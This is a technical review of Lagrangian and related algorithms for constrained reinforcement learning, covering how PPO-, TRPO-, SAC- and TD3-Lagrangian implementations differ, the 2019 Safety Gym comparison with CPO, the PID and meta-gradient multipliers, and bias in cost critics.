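TRPO-Lagrangian closely resembles the primal-dual method that Achiam and colleagues compared with CPO in 2017. If g_R and g_C are the gradients of return and cost, and H is the matrix that approximates KL divergence for small steps, TRPO-Lagrangian moves the policy in the direction

H⁻¹(g_R − λg_C)

until it reaches the KL limit. A line search then shortens the step if the full length does not improve the objective. The KL limit sets the length of the step, so TRPO has no need for an actor learning rate, and SafePO lists one only for PPO.

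When CPO can satisfy its approximate constraint, its update direction has the same form, but CPO solves for a new coefficient on g_C each time instead of carrying λ over from the previous update.

In SafePO's example, CPO would cut the predicted cost from 50 to 25 in one step if possible, and otherwise would ignore reward and only reduce cost. With the same batch, TRPO-Lagrangian with Adam and λ = 0.036 would mostly increase reward, which has 97 percent of the weight.

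The ranking can reverse later in training. Suppose the cost has fallen to 20, below the limit of 25, after a long period of violations. CPO's penalty doesn't depend on past violations, so it is zero if the best step for reward adds less than 5 to the predicted cost. TRPO-Lagrangian still has a large λ from those violations and keeps reducing cost for some time. This lag in λ makes the cost swing around the limit.

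The same inertia can be useful when predictions are wrong. Suppose CPO's approximation regularly predicts that a step will reduce cost by 5 when the real reduction is 1. CPO starts afresh at each update, so it can repeat the error indefinitely. In TRPO-Lagrangian, λ keeps growing as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, which strengthens the push to reduce cost. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to meet the limit on most of their tasks to approximation errors, though they did not test this explanation separately.

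CPO is also harder to implement than TRPO-Lagrangian, which needs only a different advantage in an existing TRPO program. CPO has to solve a problem with two constraints and handle cases where no step satisfies both.

### The PID Lagrangian

The PID Lagrangian keeps λ's memory but makes it respond faster. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the usual multiplier step is what engineers call integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated violation. They replaced it with

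λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous)),

where I is the running sum of violations, which cannot go below zero. The K_P term responds to the present violation and vanishes when the violation does. The K_D term responds to any increase in cost, even under the limit, and so can act before a violation happens. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the usual one with learning rate K_I. On a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, the usual rule made the cost oscillate at limits from 50 to 200, and adding the K_P term damped the oscillations. Raising K_I alone could also remove them, but it lowered the return, because λ then jumped between extremes and left the robot few iterations in which to learn the task. Because λ can change quickly, Stooke and colleagues used two critics instead of RCPO's single one.

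### One name, several algorithms

Results reported for "PPO-Lagrangian" may come from any of several algorithms. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who introduced OmniSafe, argued that safe reinforcement learning still lacked a unified code framework. The table compares the original version with the versions in three libraries and marks the choices that a library leaves to the user's settings.

| | Ray and colleagues | SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL |
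|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier update | Gradient descent; optimizer not given in the paper | Adam, rate 0.035 | Any PyTorch optimizer, by name | PID, gains 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 |
| Starting λ | Not given in the paper | 0.001 | User's setting, at least 0.00001 | 0 |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 | User's setting | 10 |
| Normalization | No scaling of observations or rewards | Observations; optional for rewards and costs | Optional for observations, rewards, costs and both advantages | Both advantages, in every minibatch; rewards off |
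| Stopping rule for PPO passes | Early stopping | None among the listed settings | Optional, at a chosen KL divergence | Stops above 1.5 times a KL target of 0.02 |

The entry on normalization in the original code comes from SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary, so it is less certain than the others.

FSRL differs most from the rest because its PPO-Lagrangian is a PID Lagrangian by default. With SafePO's cost of 50 and limit of 25, its first λ is 1.25 + 0.0125 + 2.5 = 3.76, which is about a hundred times SafePO's 0.036 and gives cost 79 percent of the weight. Most of the 3.76 comes from the K_D term, because the code starts with a previous violation of zero and the entire violation therefore counts as a sudden increase. If the cost is still 50 at the next update, λ drops to about 1.28.

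If the cost instead falls exactly to the limit, λ drops to 0.0125, because only the running sum still contributes to it. To hold λ at 1 with the cost at the limit, the running sum would have to reach 2,000, which takes 80 updates with the cost 25 above the limit. OmniSafe also has a PID multiplier, but its PPO-Lagrangian uses a different multiplier from a separate module.

FSRL's multipliers are also on a different scale. In each minibatch, FSRL normalizes the reward and cost advantages separately, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Because λ multiplies the normalized cost advantages, a λ of 1 in FSRL may be a much stronger or weaker penalty than a λ of 1 in another implementation. Normalization makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward. However, if a minibatch contains almost no cost, its cost advantages are mostly noise from the critic, and dividing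 by their small standard deviation amplifies that noise.

Implementations also differ in how they apply clipping. OmniSafe combines the reward and cost advantages, then applies PPO's clipping to the result. Stooke and colleagues clipped the reward and cost terms separately. FSRL clips only the reward term, so the cost term can keep lowering an action's probability after it has fallen by 20 percent. The cap on KL divergence is then the main limit on this decrease, but the code checks it only after each full pass over the data.

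Normalizing the reward changes how large λ must be. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required λ ten times larger. When they scaled rewards up or down by a factor of 10 on the basic goal task, the costs and returns during training changed greatly. They removed the effect by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. In the two-way driving example, dividing rewards by 10 would lower the critical λ from 2 to 0.2, which SafePO's multiplier could reach in 6 iterations instead of 58.

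In their own tests, SafePO's developers found that normalizing observations always helped, but normalizing rewards did not always help, particularly for the hopping and walking robots with speed limits. If the summary of the original code is right, the 2019 baseline did not normalize observations. Such differences may partly explain why published scores differ for algorithms with the same name.

According to OmniSafe, a large starting λ or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations. All four versions still require tuning the multiplier, but comparisons between algorithms often keep a library's default values.

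PPO-Lagrangian remains a common choice when a paper's new idea lies elsewhere. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about translating safety rules into costs. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Training then uses the PPO-Lagrangian loop, with a separate multiplier, limit and cost advantage for each rule. Unlike the library versions, this loop subtracts the weighted cost advantages without dividing by one plus the multipliers, and it takes a plain gradient step on each multiplier after the policy update. With SafePO's numbers, that step would give a multiplier of 0.876.

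## The Safety Gym results of 2019

Ray and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with CPO on Safety Gym. The two Lagrangian methods kept cost close to the limit and CPO did not, the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues had found in 2017.

### Three robots, three tasks, 18 environments

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forward or backward. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs and 12 controls, two at each hip and one at each knee. Its designers shaped it so that it should stay upright and move around a little when it takes random actions.

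Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal it drives or walks to a circle, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box into a circle. After each success the simulator picks a new target and the episode continues. The robot also earns a small reward for getting closer to the target, so its first success doesn't have to come by chance.

The obstacles include hazards, which the robot can drive through; vases, which are light blocks it can knock aside; solid pillars; and gremlins, which move by themselves. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. The table shows which of these add to the cost.

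| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels into 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments have no obstacles and are for debugging. The robot senses its surroundings through a simplified lidar with separate readings for each kind of object. The layouts are random, so the policy has to work from those readings.

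The cost at each time step is at most 1, so touching two gremlins at once adds no more cost than touching the edge of a hazard. The cost therefore measures how long the robot behaves unsafely, but not how badly.

### Runs and scores

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms: PPO and TRPO with no constraint, the Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. Every constrained run used the limit of 25. The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo agents for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings by hand.

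Ray and colleagues measured the average return, the average episodic cost and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate depends on how long training lasts. If a run averages a cost of 0.1 per step for the first million steps and 0.02 from then on, its cost rate after ten million steps is 0.028. That is above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit, although the current policy's average cost is only 20 per episode. After 20 million steps the rate would be 0.024, with no further change in behavior. Ray and colleagues accept this weakness, and also that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. They prefer the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit.

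To average over environments, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. For cost they used only the part above the limit:

normalized violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25).

With a cost limit of 25, if PPO has a cost of 125 on a task and another algorithm has 45, the second algorithm's violation is (45 − 25)/(125 − 25) = 0.2. Costs under the limit count as zero violation, so staying far below the limit on one task cannot make up for exceeding it on another. This rule also gives a positive score to an algorithm whose runs scatter evenly around 25, because only the runs above the limit count. Ray and colleagues therefore ask only that the average violation be zero or within noise of zero.

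### The averages

Each cell below gives the normalized return and then the normalized violation. The last column is the normalized cost rate over all 18 environments.

| Algorithm | All 18 | Point | Car | Doggo | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094, 1.132 | 1.436, 0.975 | 1.158, 0.909 | 0.688, 1.513 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24, 0.026 | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.245 |
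| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331, 0.018 | 0.565, 0.014 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784, 0.593 | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.552, 1.065 | 0.646 |

On a task where PPO has a cost of 125, these overall violations would mean that TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit by about 2, PPO-Lagrangian by about 3 and CPO by about 59. On the Doggo tasks, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which was trained without one.

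The low returns of the Lagrangian methods are harder to interpret because the benchmark doesn't report the best return possible within the safety limit. Returns are measured relative to those of PPO, which ignores the obstacles, so TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.331 doesn't mean that it missed two-thirds of the return a safe robot could achieve. The safety limit also stays at 25 when the obstacles get denser, so some of the drop in TRPO-Lagrangian's return, from 0.509 on level 1 to 0.153 on level 2, may be unavoidable.

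Scores also depend on which tasks are included. Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six environments to researchers with little computing power. Four of the six use the Point robot, and five are at difficulty level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 on this subset and 0.331 on the full set, so scores from the two sets are not comparable.

### How the 2017 finding fell

In 2017, CPO kept cost near the limit throughout training, while the learned multiplier often adjusted too late. In Safety Gym, CPO failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment, and its cost rate during training was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO." Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and an equal contributor to the Safety Gym paper, so hostility to CPO is unlikely to explain the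 result.

The two studies differ in their algorithms and tuning as well as their tasks. The 2017 version of CPO could use a network trained to predict failures to add an early warning to the cost, and the 2019 version lacked this option. The multiplier's learning rate was also barely tuned in the 2017 comparison. Better tuning may explain why the Lagrangian methods improved, and harder tasks or the missing predictor may explain why CPO got worse, but no experiment separated these causes.

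A later rerun partly supports the new ranking. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) reran the 2019 baselines on the six-environment subset and found that CPO exceeded the limit in all six environments, while each Lagrangian method exceeded it in at least one. According to the paper, every method was recorded after one or two million steps, but the learning curves also mark the baselines' scores after the full 10 or 100 million. If the CPO finding refers to the shorter runs, it is weak evidence about whether CPO meets the limit by the end of training.

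### What the ranking rule decides

CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but it ranks lower because of the rule that any policy that violates the constraints ranks below every policy that satisfies them.

CPO looks better when compared with a random mix of two other policies. Suppose a robot flips a coin before each episode to choose between the policies trained by unconstrained TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Based on the averages over all 18 environments, it would have a return of 0.71 and a violation of at most 0.575. CPO had a somewhat higher return, 0.784, with slightly more violation, 0.593. CPO's trade-off between return and cost was therefore unremarkable but not bad. Its failure was that it did not keep cost within the specified limit.

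That is a serious failure for an algorithm meant to meet a limit. If 25 is a real safety requirement, the strict rule is right. But the rule would also rank a robot that stands still, far from every obstacle, above one that does the task well at a cost of 26. PPO-Lagrangian's Doggo policies were close to that extreme, with a normalized return of 0.0.

The rule cannot rank two agents that both violate the constraint, and every constrained algorithm in the table has an average violation above zero. It is hard to judge from three seeds whether 0.026 is within noise. Neither Lagrangian method is better overall, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. No one checked whether CPO, given a limit well below 25, would have ended near 25 with a competitive return, though this test would have been informative and taken little compute.

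### Approximation error and tuning

Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's failure on approximation errors. Achiam (2021) gave a more specific diagnosis in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CPO constrains a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's cost computed from the old policy's data. The results indicated that CPO had constrained the surrogate correctly, so Achiam inferred that the surrogate was inaccurate.

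This fits the success of the Lagrangian methods, whose multiplier responds to measured cost. It remains an inference, because neither the paper nor the thesis reports a run of CPO with a more accurate surrogate.

Tuning is the main rival explanation for the differences between algorithms. Ray and colleagues warn readers not to treat results from their hand-tuned settings as the best each class of algorithm can do. Achiam argues more generally in the thesis that differences in reported performance between deep learning methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. The gap in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably too large and too consistent across robots to come from tuning alone, but tuning could well explain all of the gap in return between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

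### What Achiam concluded

In the thesis, Achiam accepts the reversal, stating that Lagrangian methods met the safety goals more reliably than CPO on a broader set of tasks, and credits Safety Gym with exposing CPO's limits. Achiam doesn't withdraw the older complaint that the multiplier adapts too slowly. Because the ordinary Lagrangian method's cost oscillates, Achiam calls it unsuitable where even one violation during training would be catastrophic. The PID Lagrangian was meant to combine the reliability of Lagrangian methods with CPO's quick response.

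The thesis describes Safety Gym as useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards only crudely represent those that real robots face.

### Has anyone solved the Doggo tasks?

The Lagrangian methods did worst with Doggo. They earned a reasonable return with Point but could not teach Doggo to walk safely, although ordinary PPO and TRPO taught it to walk. A likely reason is that Doggo moves around even under random actions, so it can accumulate cost before it learns a useful gait. The multiplier would then rise, reward would lose weight in the objective, and the easiest way to lower cost would be to stop moving. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation and said only that the tasks needed further research.

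Looser cost limits help agents earn higher returns. In the PID experiments, which Achiam reprints, Doggo earned returns of roughly 8 to 14 on the level 2 Goal task with a limit of 50. Even the plain multiplier method earned a return there, though its cost oscillated around the limit. These experiments also used a larger policy network with memory, so the higher limit may not fully explain these returns.

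At least one Doggo task can be solved within the original limit of 25. An agent built by As and colleagues, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, solved the level 1 Goal task in two million steps, a fiftieth of the training used in 2019. It worked from camera images, without readings of its joint angles. It also used a Lagrange multiplier, so multipliers themselves were not what had kept Doggo from walking safely.

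In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) got a much higher return on the same task with a version of SAC-Lagrangian, but its cost was slightly over 25. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate lowered both the cost and the return. They report a significant improvement in safety but do not state that the average cost fell below the limit.

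Both papers used the six-environment subset, whose only Doggo task is the level 1 Goal task. Their results don't show whether any method can solve the other five Doggo tasks at a limit of 25.

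## Off-policy versions built on SAC, TD3 and DDPG, since 2020

Ray and colleagues trained even their simpler robots for ten million steps. A run that long contains 250,000 unsafe steps if it averages exactly the limit of 25 per episode. In simulation these waste only computing time, but each one could damage a real car or robot. Off-policy algorithms need fewer steps because they reuse stored data, and a run of one million steps at the same rate contains 25,000 unsafe steps. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made every algorithm in *SafeRL-Kit*, their simulated-driving library, off-policy.

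### The SAC-Lagrangian loop

SAC-Lagrangian stores each transition as (s, a, r, c, s′), which is SAC's usual record plus the cost c. A typical replay buffer holds a million transitions, and each update draws a random batch of 256.

The algorithm first trains two reward critics. Each moves toward

r + γ[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy and α is the temperature, the weight on randomness. The cost critic moves toward

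c + γQ_C(s′, a′),

without the bonus for randomness. Because a′ comes from the current policy, a transition that an old policy recorded can still teach the critics about the new one.

Next comes the actor. In the code of OmniSafe (2023), it minimizes

[α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) + λQ_C(s, a)] / (1 + λ),

where s is a stored state and a is again a fresh action. PPO raises or lowers the probability of actions the robot has tried. SAC instead computes how the critics' predictions would change if the action changed slightly. Suppose that near a hazard, steering one degree further away lowers the predicted return by 0.4 and the predicted cost by 0.3. At λ = 1 the extra degree is a net loss of 0.1, and at λ = 2 it is a net gain of 0.2, so the actor learns to steer away. The robot need not have tried the sharper turn, but the cost critic must then be right about an action for which it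 may have no data.

The temperature can be fixed or learned. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) treats a learned temperature as a second Lagrange multiplier, which enforces a minimum level of randomness while λ enforces the cost limit. The two constraints can conflict near a hazard, where random steering adds cost.

Some implementations cap λ in the multiplier step. *RBGA* (2026), which trains simulated robot hands, keeps it between 0 and 5. A cap stops cost from overwhelming reward, but if a task needs a weight of 8 to meet its cost limit, a multiplier capped at 5 is too small to enforce that limit.

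The actor may have to learn far more slowly than the critics. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses SAC-Lagrangian as a baseline, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the critics and 0.000005 for the actor on goal-and-hazard tasks. Raising the actor's rate to 0.0003 reduced the return on the basic point-robot task to about zero. This fits the theory, which requires critics to learn faster than the actor, although the paper uses equal rates on its speed-limit tasks.

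### What changes for TD3 and DDPG

TD3 and DDPG have actors that output one definite action, so the entropy term disappears:

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λQ_C(s, π(s))] / (1 + λ).

TD3-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian explore by adding noise to the actions. TD3-Lagrangian keeps TD3's refinements, but its actor loss uses only one of the two reward critics. DDPG-Lagrangian has a single reward critic. OmniSafe updates the Lagrange multiplier in the same way for the SAC, TD3 and DDPG versions.

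### Which costs should move the multiplier?

PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier λ using costs from the batch it has just collected. An off-policy algorithm's replay buffer contains costs from older policies, so its designers have to choose how to estimate the current policy's cost for this update.

One choice is the cost critic. Zhang and colleagues update λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · average of [Q_C(s, π(s)) − d]),

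averaging over stored states. They take this from a 2020 paper by Ha and others, who trained a real four-legged robot. The update needs no finished episodes, and it evaluates the current policy's actions. But the states come from older policies, and the critic predicts a discounted sum, which at γ = 0.99 is only about a tenth of the total for a 1,000-step episode. A designer who enters 25 as the limit would therefore permit about ten times the intended cost.

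Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.1, which by the same arithmetic allows about one unsafe step in a thousand. Their Lagrangian method ended far above this limit, with average episode costs of 7.28 on a speed-limit task and 9.23 in a driving simulator. They also found the method sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value.

A fixed penalty did better in their tests. The penalty is five times the amount by which predicted cost exceeds the limit, and zero below the limit. Its episode costs were 5.44 and 4.29 on the two tasks, with a higher reward on the first and almost the same success rate on the second. In the earlier example of the two ways of driving, multiplying the excess by any factor above 2 makes the 30 percent mixture the best policy. No fixed penalty on the whole cost can do this.

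λ can instead be updated from measured episode costs. OmniSafe does this after a warm-up period, and FSRL passes the measured training cost to its PID rule. Hogewind and colleagues chose measured costs because when the same critic trains the actor and sets λ, as in WCSAC, a 2021 variant of SAC-Lagrangian, any bias in the critic harms both. Published formulas don't reliably show which method was used. For example, *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives the critic-based update, but its baselines run on OmniSafe's code.

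Measured costs are available only at the end of an episode, so the step size for λ must be chosen carefully. On its speed-limit tasks, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* updates λ once per episode, applying Adam to log λ at a rate of 0.0001. If the paper reports all the relevant settings, λ can change by only about 10 percent over a thousand episodes, so it acts almost like a fixed penalty.

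Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a third route and averaged the cost of the most recent transitions. This works because Roy's constraints limit the share of time steps on which something happens, such as standing in lava. Roy describes a three-way trade-off, first published in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021):

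- If the policy changes after every step, only one sample from the current policy is available for updating λ, and the estimate is very noisy.
- If the policy stays frozen until a large batch has accumulated, the estimate is fresh and steady, but training takes many more steps.
- If λ changes often and the batch contains many older samples, λ overshoots and has trouble settling. Roy saw this in preliminary experiments.

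The overshoot occurs because λ keeps rising while the average over a window of past steps is above the limit, even if the current policy is already safe. Suppose the limit is 2.5 percent of steps, and the policy improves suddenly from 5 percent to 1 percent. The average stays above the limit until five-eighths of the window comes from the improved policy, which takes 1,250 steps for a window of 2,000 and 625,000 steps for a full buffer of a million.

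In a small navigation task, Roy updated λ every 2,000 steps from the last 2,000 transitions, so each transition was used once. In a much larger game world, Roy updated λ at every step from the last 5,000 transitions, with a learning rate 600 times lower. With Adam, λ can still move about three times as far per 2,000 steps at the lower rate, because it is updated 2,000 times as often. Roy calls both settings good compromises but doesn't compare them on the same task. Roy also tested TD3-Lagrangian on the small task, where, averaged over five seeds, it performed well and satisfied every constraint.

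### D4PG and a learned step size

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, combined RCPO with D4PG, a version of DDPG that runs many actors in parallel and whose critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. Like RCPO, the resulting algorithm, RC-D4PG, has a single critic trained on r − λc. The buffer stores r and c separately, so the algorithm can recompute the penalized reward of an old transition with the latest λ. A second buffer holds episode costs for updating the multiplier.

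Their main proposal, MetaL, also learns the multiplier's step size. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Update λ from a stored episode cost, with step size α₁·exp(α_λ), where α₁ is fixed and α_λ is learned.
2. Update the critic and actor on part of a batch, using the new λ.
3. Measure the critic's prediction error on the rest of the batch.
4. Adjust α_λ in the direction that would have reduced that error.

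The adjustment in step 4 is proportional to the violation, so it shrinks as the cost approaches its limit. The error in step 3 measures how well the critic predicts penalized reward, not whether the policy is safe. On a cart-pole task whose limit was impossible to meet, the step size fell to nearly zero and λ settled at a constant value. RC-D4PG kept optimizing to meet the limit on the same task, and its return was poor.

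The experiments covered four simulated bodies, several limits and four difficulty settings, with eight seeds each. Some of the limits were deliberately impossible to meet. The table averages over all of these runs. "Overshoot" is the average amount by which the agent exceeded the limit, and the last column is return minus 1,000 times overshoot.

| Algorithm | Return | Overshoot | Penalized return |
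|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| RC-D4PG | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
| Fixed λ = 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

MetaL ranks first by this measure, but its lead over a fixed weight of 0.1 is modest. It also violates the limits more than RC-D4PG, and would rank below it if the penalty per unit of overshoot were more than about 3,900 points instead of 1,000. The ordinary learned multiplier did no better on average than a fixed weight of 1, which had the same overshoot and a slightly higher return. Including impossible limits lowers the average score of a method that keeps adjusting to meet them. Where the limit was achievable, Calian and colleagues found MetaL and RC-D4PG comparable.

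### The same code with different scores

OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives benchmark scores on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit on nine of them, DDPG-Lagrangian on seven and TD3-Lagrangian on six. The versions with PID multipliers did no better, staying within the limit on seven, six and six tasks respectively.

Liu and colleagues ran the same library's SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian with the same limit and numbers of steps, three million for the humanoid and the goal tasks and one million for the rest. The first five tasks below have a speed limit. Each cell gives the return, followed by the average cost and its standard deviation.

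| Task | SAC-Lagrangian, OmniSafe | SAC-Lagrangian, Liu and colleagues | TD3-Lagrangian, OmniSafe | TD3-Lagrangian, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1897, 5.7 ± 7.8 | 1331, 22.1 ± 32.9 | 1944, 63.3 ± 46.9 | 2540, 20.0 ± 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2834, 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3322, 195.3 ± 389.3 | 2741, 10.5 ± 14.5 | 2186, 9.9 ± 5.4 |
| Hopper | 963, 20.2 ± 28.5 | 932, 17.1 ± 34.1 | 929, 40.7 ± 31.0 | 1096, 72.9 ± 111.1 |
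| Walker2d | 2676, 30.7 ± 32.3 | 921, 27.1 ± 36.9 | 2996, 22.5 ± 17.0 | 2680, 14.1 ± 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 5940, 17.6 ± 6.2 | 5974, 0.5 ± 4.3 | 5752, 10.7 ± 23.6 | 6085, 28.6 ± 40.1 |
| Point robot, goals | 21.5, 19.2 ± 9.7 | 20.6, 21.3 ± 24.4 | 25.3, 28.0 ± 15.8 | 23.5, 24.1 ± 22.0 |
| Car robot, goals | 10.8, 22.7 ± 28.9 | 34.8, 25.9 ± 25.5 | 7.3, 33.8 ± 31.0 | 29.9, 27.3 ± 25.3 |

The two sets often differ on whether an algorithm meets the limit. Different sensor settings may explain the gap on the car task, but chance variation across a handful of seeds is the more likely cause on the speed-limit tasks.

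Many of the standard deviations exceed the mean. Since cost cannot be negative, this means a few results were very bad and many were good. On a swimming task not shown here, OmniSafe reports a cost of 22.70 ± 32.10 for SAC-Lagrangian. Three values of 0, 0 and 68.1 have the same mean and standard deviation, so the average cost can be under the limit even when one policy is far above it.

The HalfCheetah cost of 195.3 ± 389.3 shows a similar pattern. Five policies would produce almost exactly these figures if one broke the speed limit on nearly every step and the other four hardly ever did. A policy that speeds this often would also explain the high return of 3,322, which the paper marks in bold as one of the two best on that task.

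Tighter limits made the results more erratic on Hopper. As the limit fell from 25 to 15 to 5, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost rose from 17.1 to 22.6 to 32.7, while TD3-Lagrangian's went from 72.9 to 7.3 to 390.2. On the point-robot task, both algorithms followed the limit closely, with costs of 5.1 and 4.1 at the tightest limit.

### SGPC's added constraint

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to λ falling once the cost is under the limit, because maximizing reward can then push the cost back over it. To address this, their safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC) adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall.

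During each actor update, SGPC tries small random changes to the actor's proposed action, 15 of them on speed-limit tasks and 63 on navigation tasks. It gives each change a score,

0.1 × (size of the change) + (predicted cost above the limit, if any),

and picks the lowest, with "no change" among the options. Suppose the limit is 25 and the proposed action has a predicted cost of 30, for a score of 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the prediction to 27 scores 2.02, so it becomes the reference action. The actor's loss then includes μ times the distance to that reference. When no change scores better, the extra term is zero, but μ keeps its value for the next time. The search happens only in training, and the robot always executes the actor's own action.

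With SGPC, both SAC and TD3 kept average costs within the limit of 25 on all eight tasks, and within limits of 15 and 5 on all four tasks tested at those limits. Without it, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit of 25 on four of the eight tasks and TD3-Lagrangian on five. On Walker2d, SAC's return rose from 921 to 2,831 while its cost fell from 27.1 to 1.5.

The gain from SGPC is less clear on navigation. On the point-robot task, TD3-Lagrangian trained with a cost limit of 5 had a return of 22.7 at a cost of 4.1, and TD3 with SGPC had a return of 22.1 at a cost of 3.0. A designer could get nearly the same result on this task by tightening the plain method's limit. On Ant, however, no tested limit brought either plain method close to SAC with SGPC, which had a return of 2,886 at a cost of 7.0. The highest return from a plain method was TD3-Lagrangian's 2,540, at a cost of 20.0.

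The point-robot return of 25.6 for SAC with SGPC, obtained with the default 64 candidate actions, also looks lucky. With 16, 256 or 1,024 candidates the return was about 20 ± 10, which is what five policies would give if four earned 25 and one earned nothing. Plain SAC-Lagrangian showed the same pattern, at 20.6 ± 10.3, so SGPC probably did not fix whatever stops some runs from learning. On Hopper, where the default is 16 candidates, using 64 gave an average cost of 41.9, well over the limit.

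### Steps compared with on-policy training

On the point-robot goal task, OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian reached a higher return and a lower cost than its on-policy TRPO-Lagrangian, with less than a third of the training steps. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 21.5 and a cost of 19.2 after three million steps, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.5 and a cost of 23.0 after ten million.

Liu and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with SGPC against two on-policy methods for constrained problems, CPO and CUP, at equal numbers of steps. After three million steps on the point-robot task, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 20.6, compared with 9.9 for CUP and 7.1 for CPO, and all three met the limit. Results on the speed-limit tasks were less one-sided. On Hopper, after one million steps, CUP had a return of 1,386, higher than both SAC methods, and its cost of 10.9 was within the limit. The on-policy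 methods were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. The comparison also leaves out PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, the closest on-policy counterparts.

Off-policy training can still be long. Calian and colleagues trained each agent for 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 20 million steps, twice as many as Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained SAC and TD3 on Safety Gym with fixed weights on cost and no multiplier. Both struggled to learn without periodic resets, and they struggled more as the weight increased. A rising λ increases the weight on cost, so it moves SAC and TD3 toward the settings in which they learn worst.

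## How errors in the cost critic reach the multiplier

Cost critics tend to underestimate the policy's cost. The problem is worst in off-policy methods, where the actor is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost. Some of these methods also use the critic's estimates to update λ, so one underestimate can both steer the actor toward a high-cost action and reduce the penalty.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

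Suppose a critic's estimate for each action equals the true cost plus a random error that averages zero. For an action picked in advance, the estimate is right on average. But an actor that minimizes cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, and an action can have the lowest estimate because of a lucky error. If ε_a is the error on action a, then

E[min_a (Q_C(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q_C(s, a).

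The lowest cost estimate can't exceed the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost, and that estimate averages to the true minimum. The lowest estimate is therefore, on average, no higher than the true minimum. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to cost critics in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It goes back to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on ordinary Q-learning, where the agent maximizes reward and the same effect makes estimates too high.

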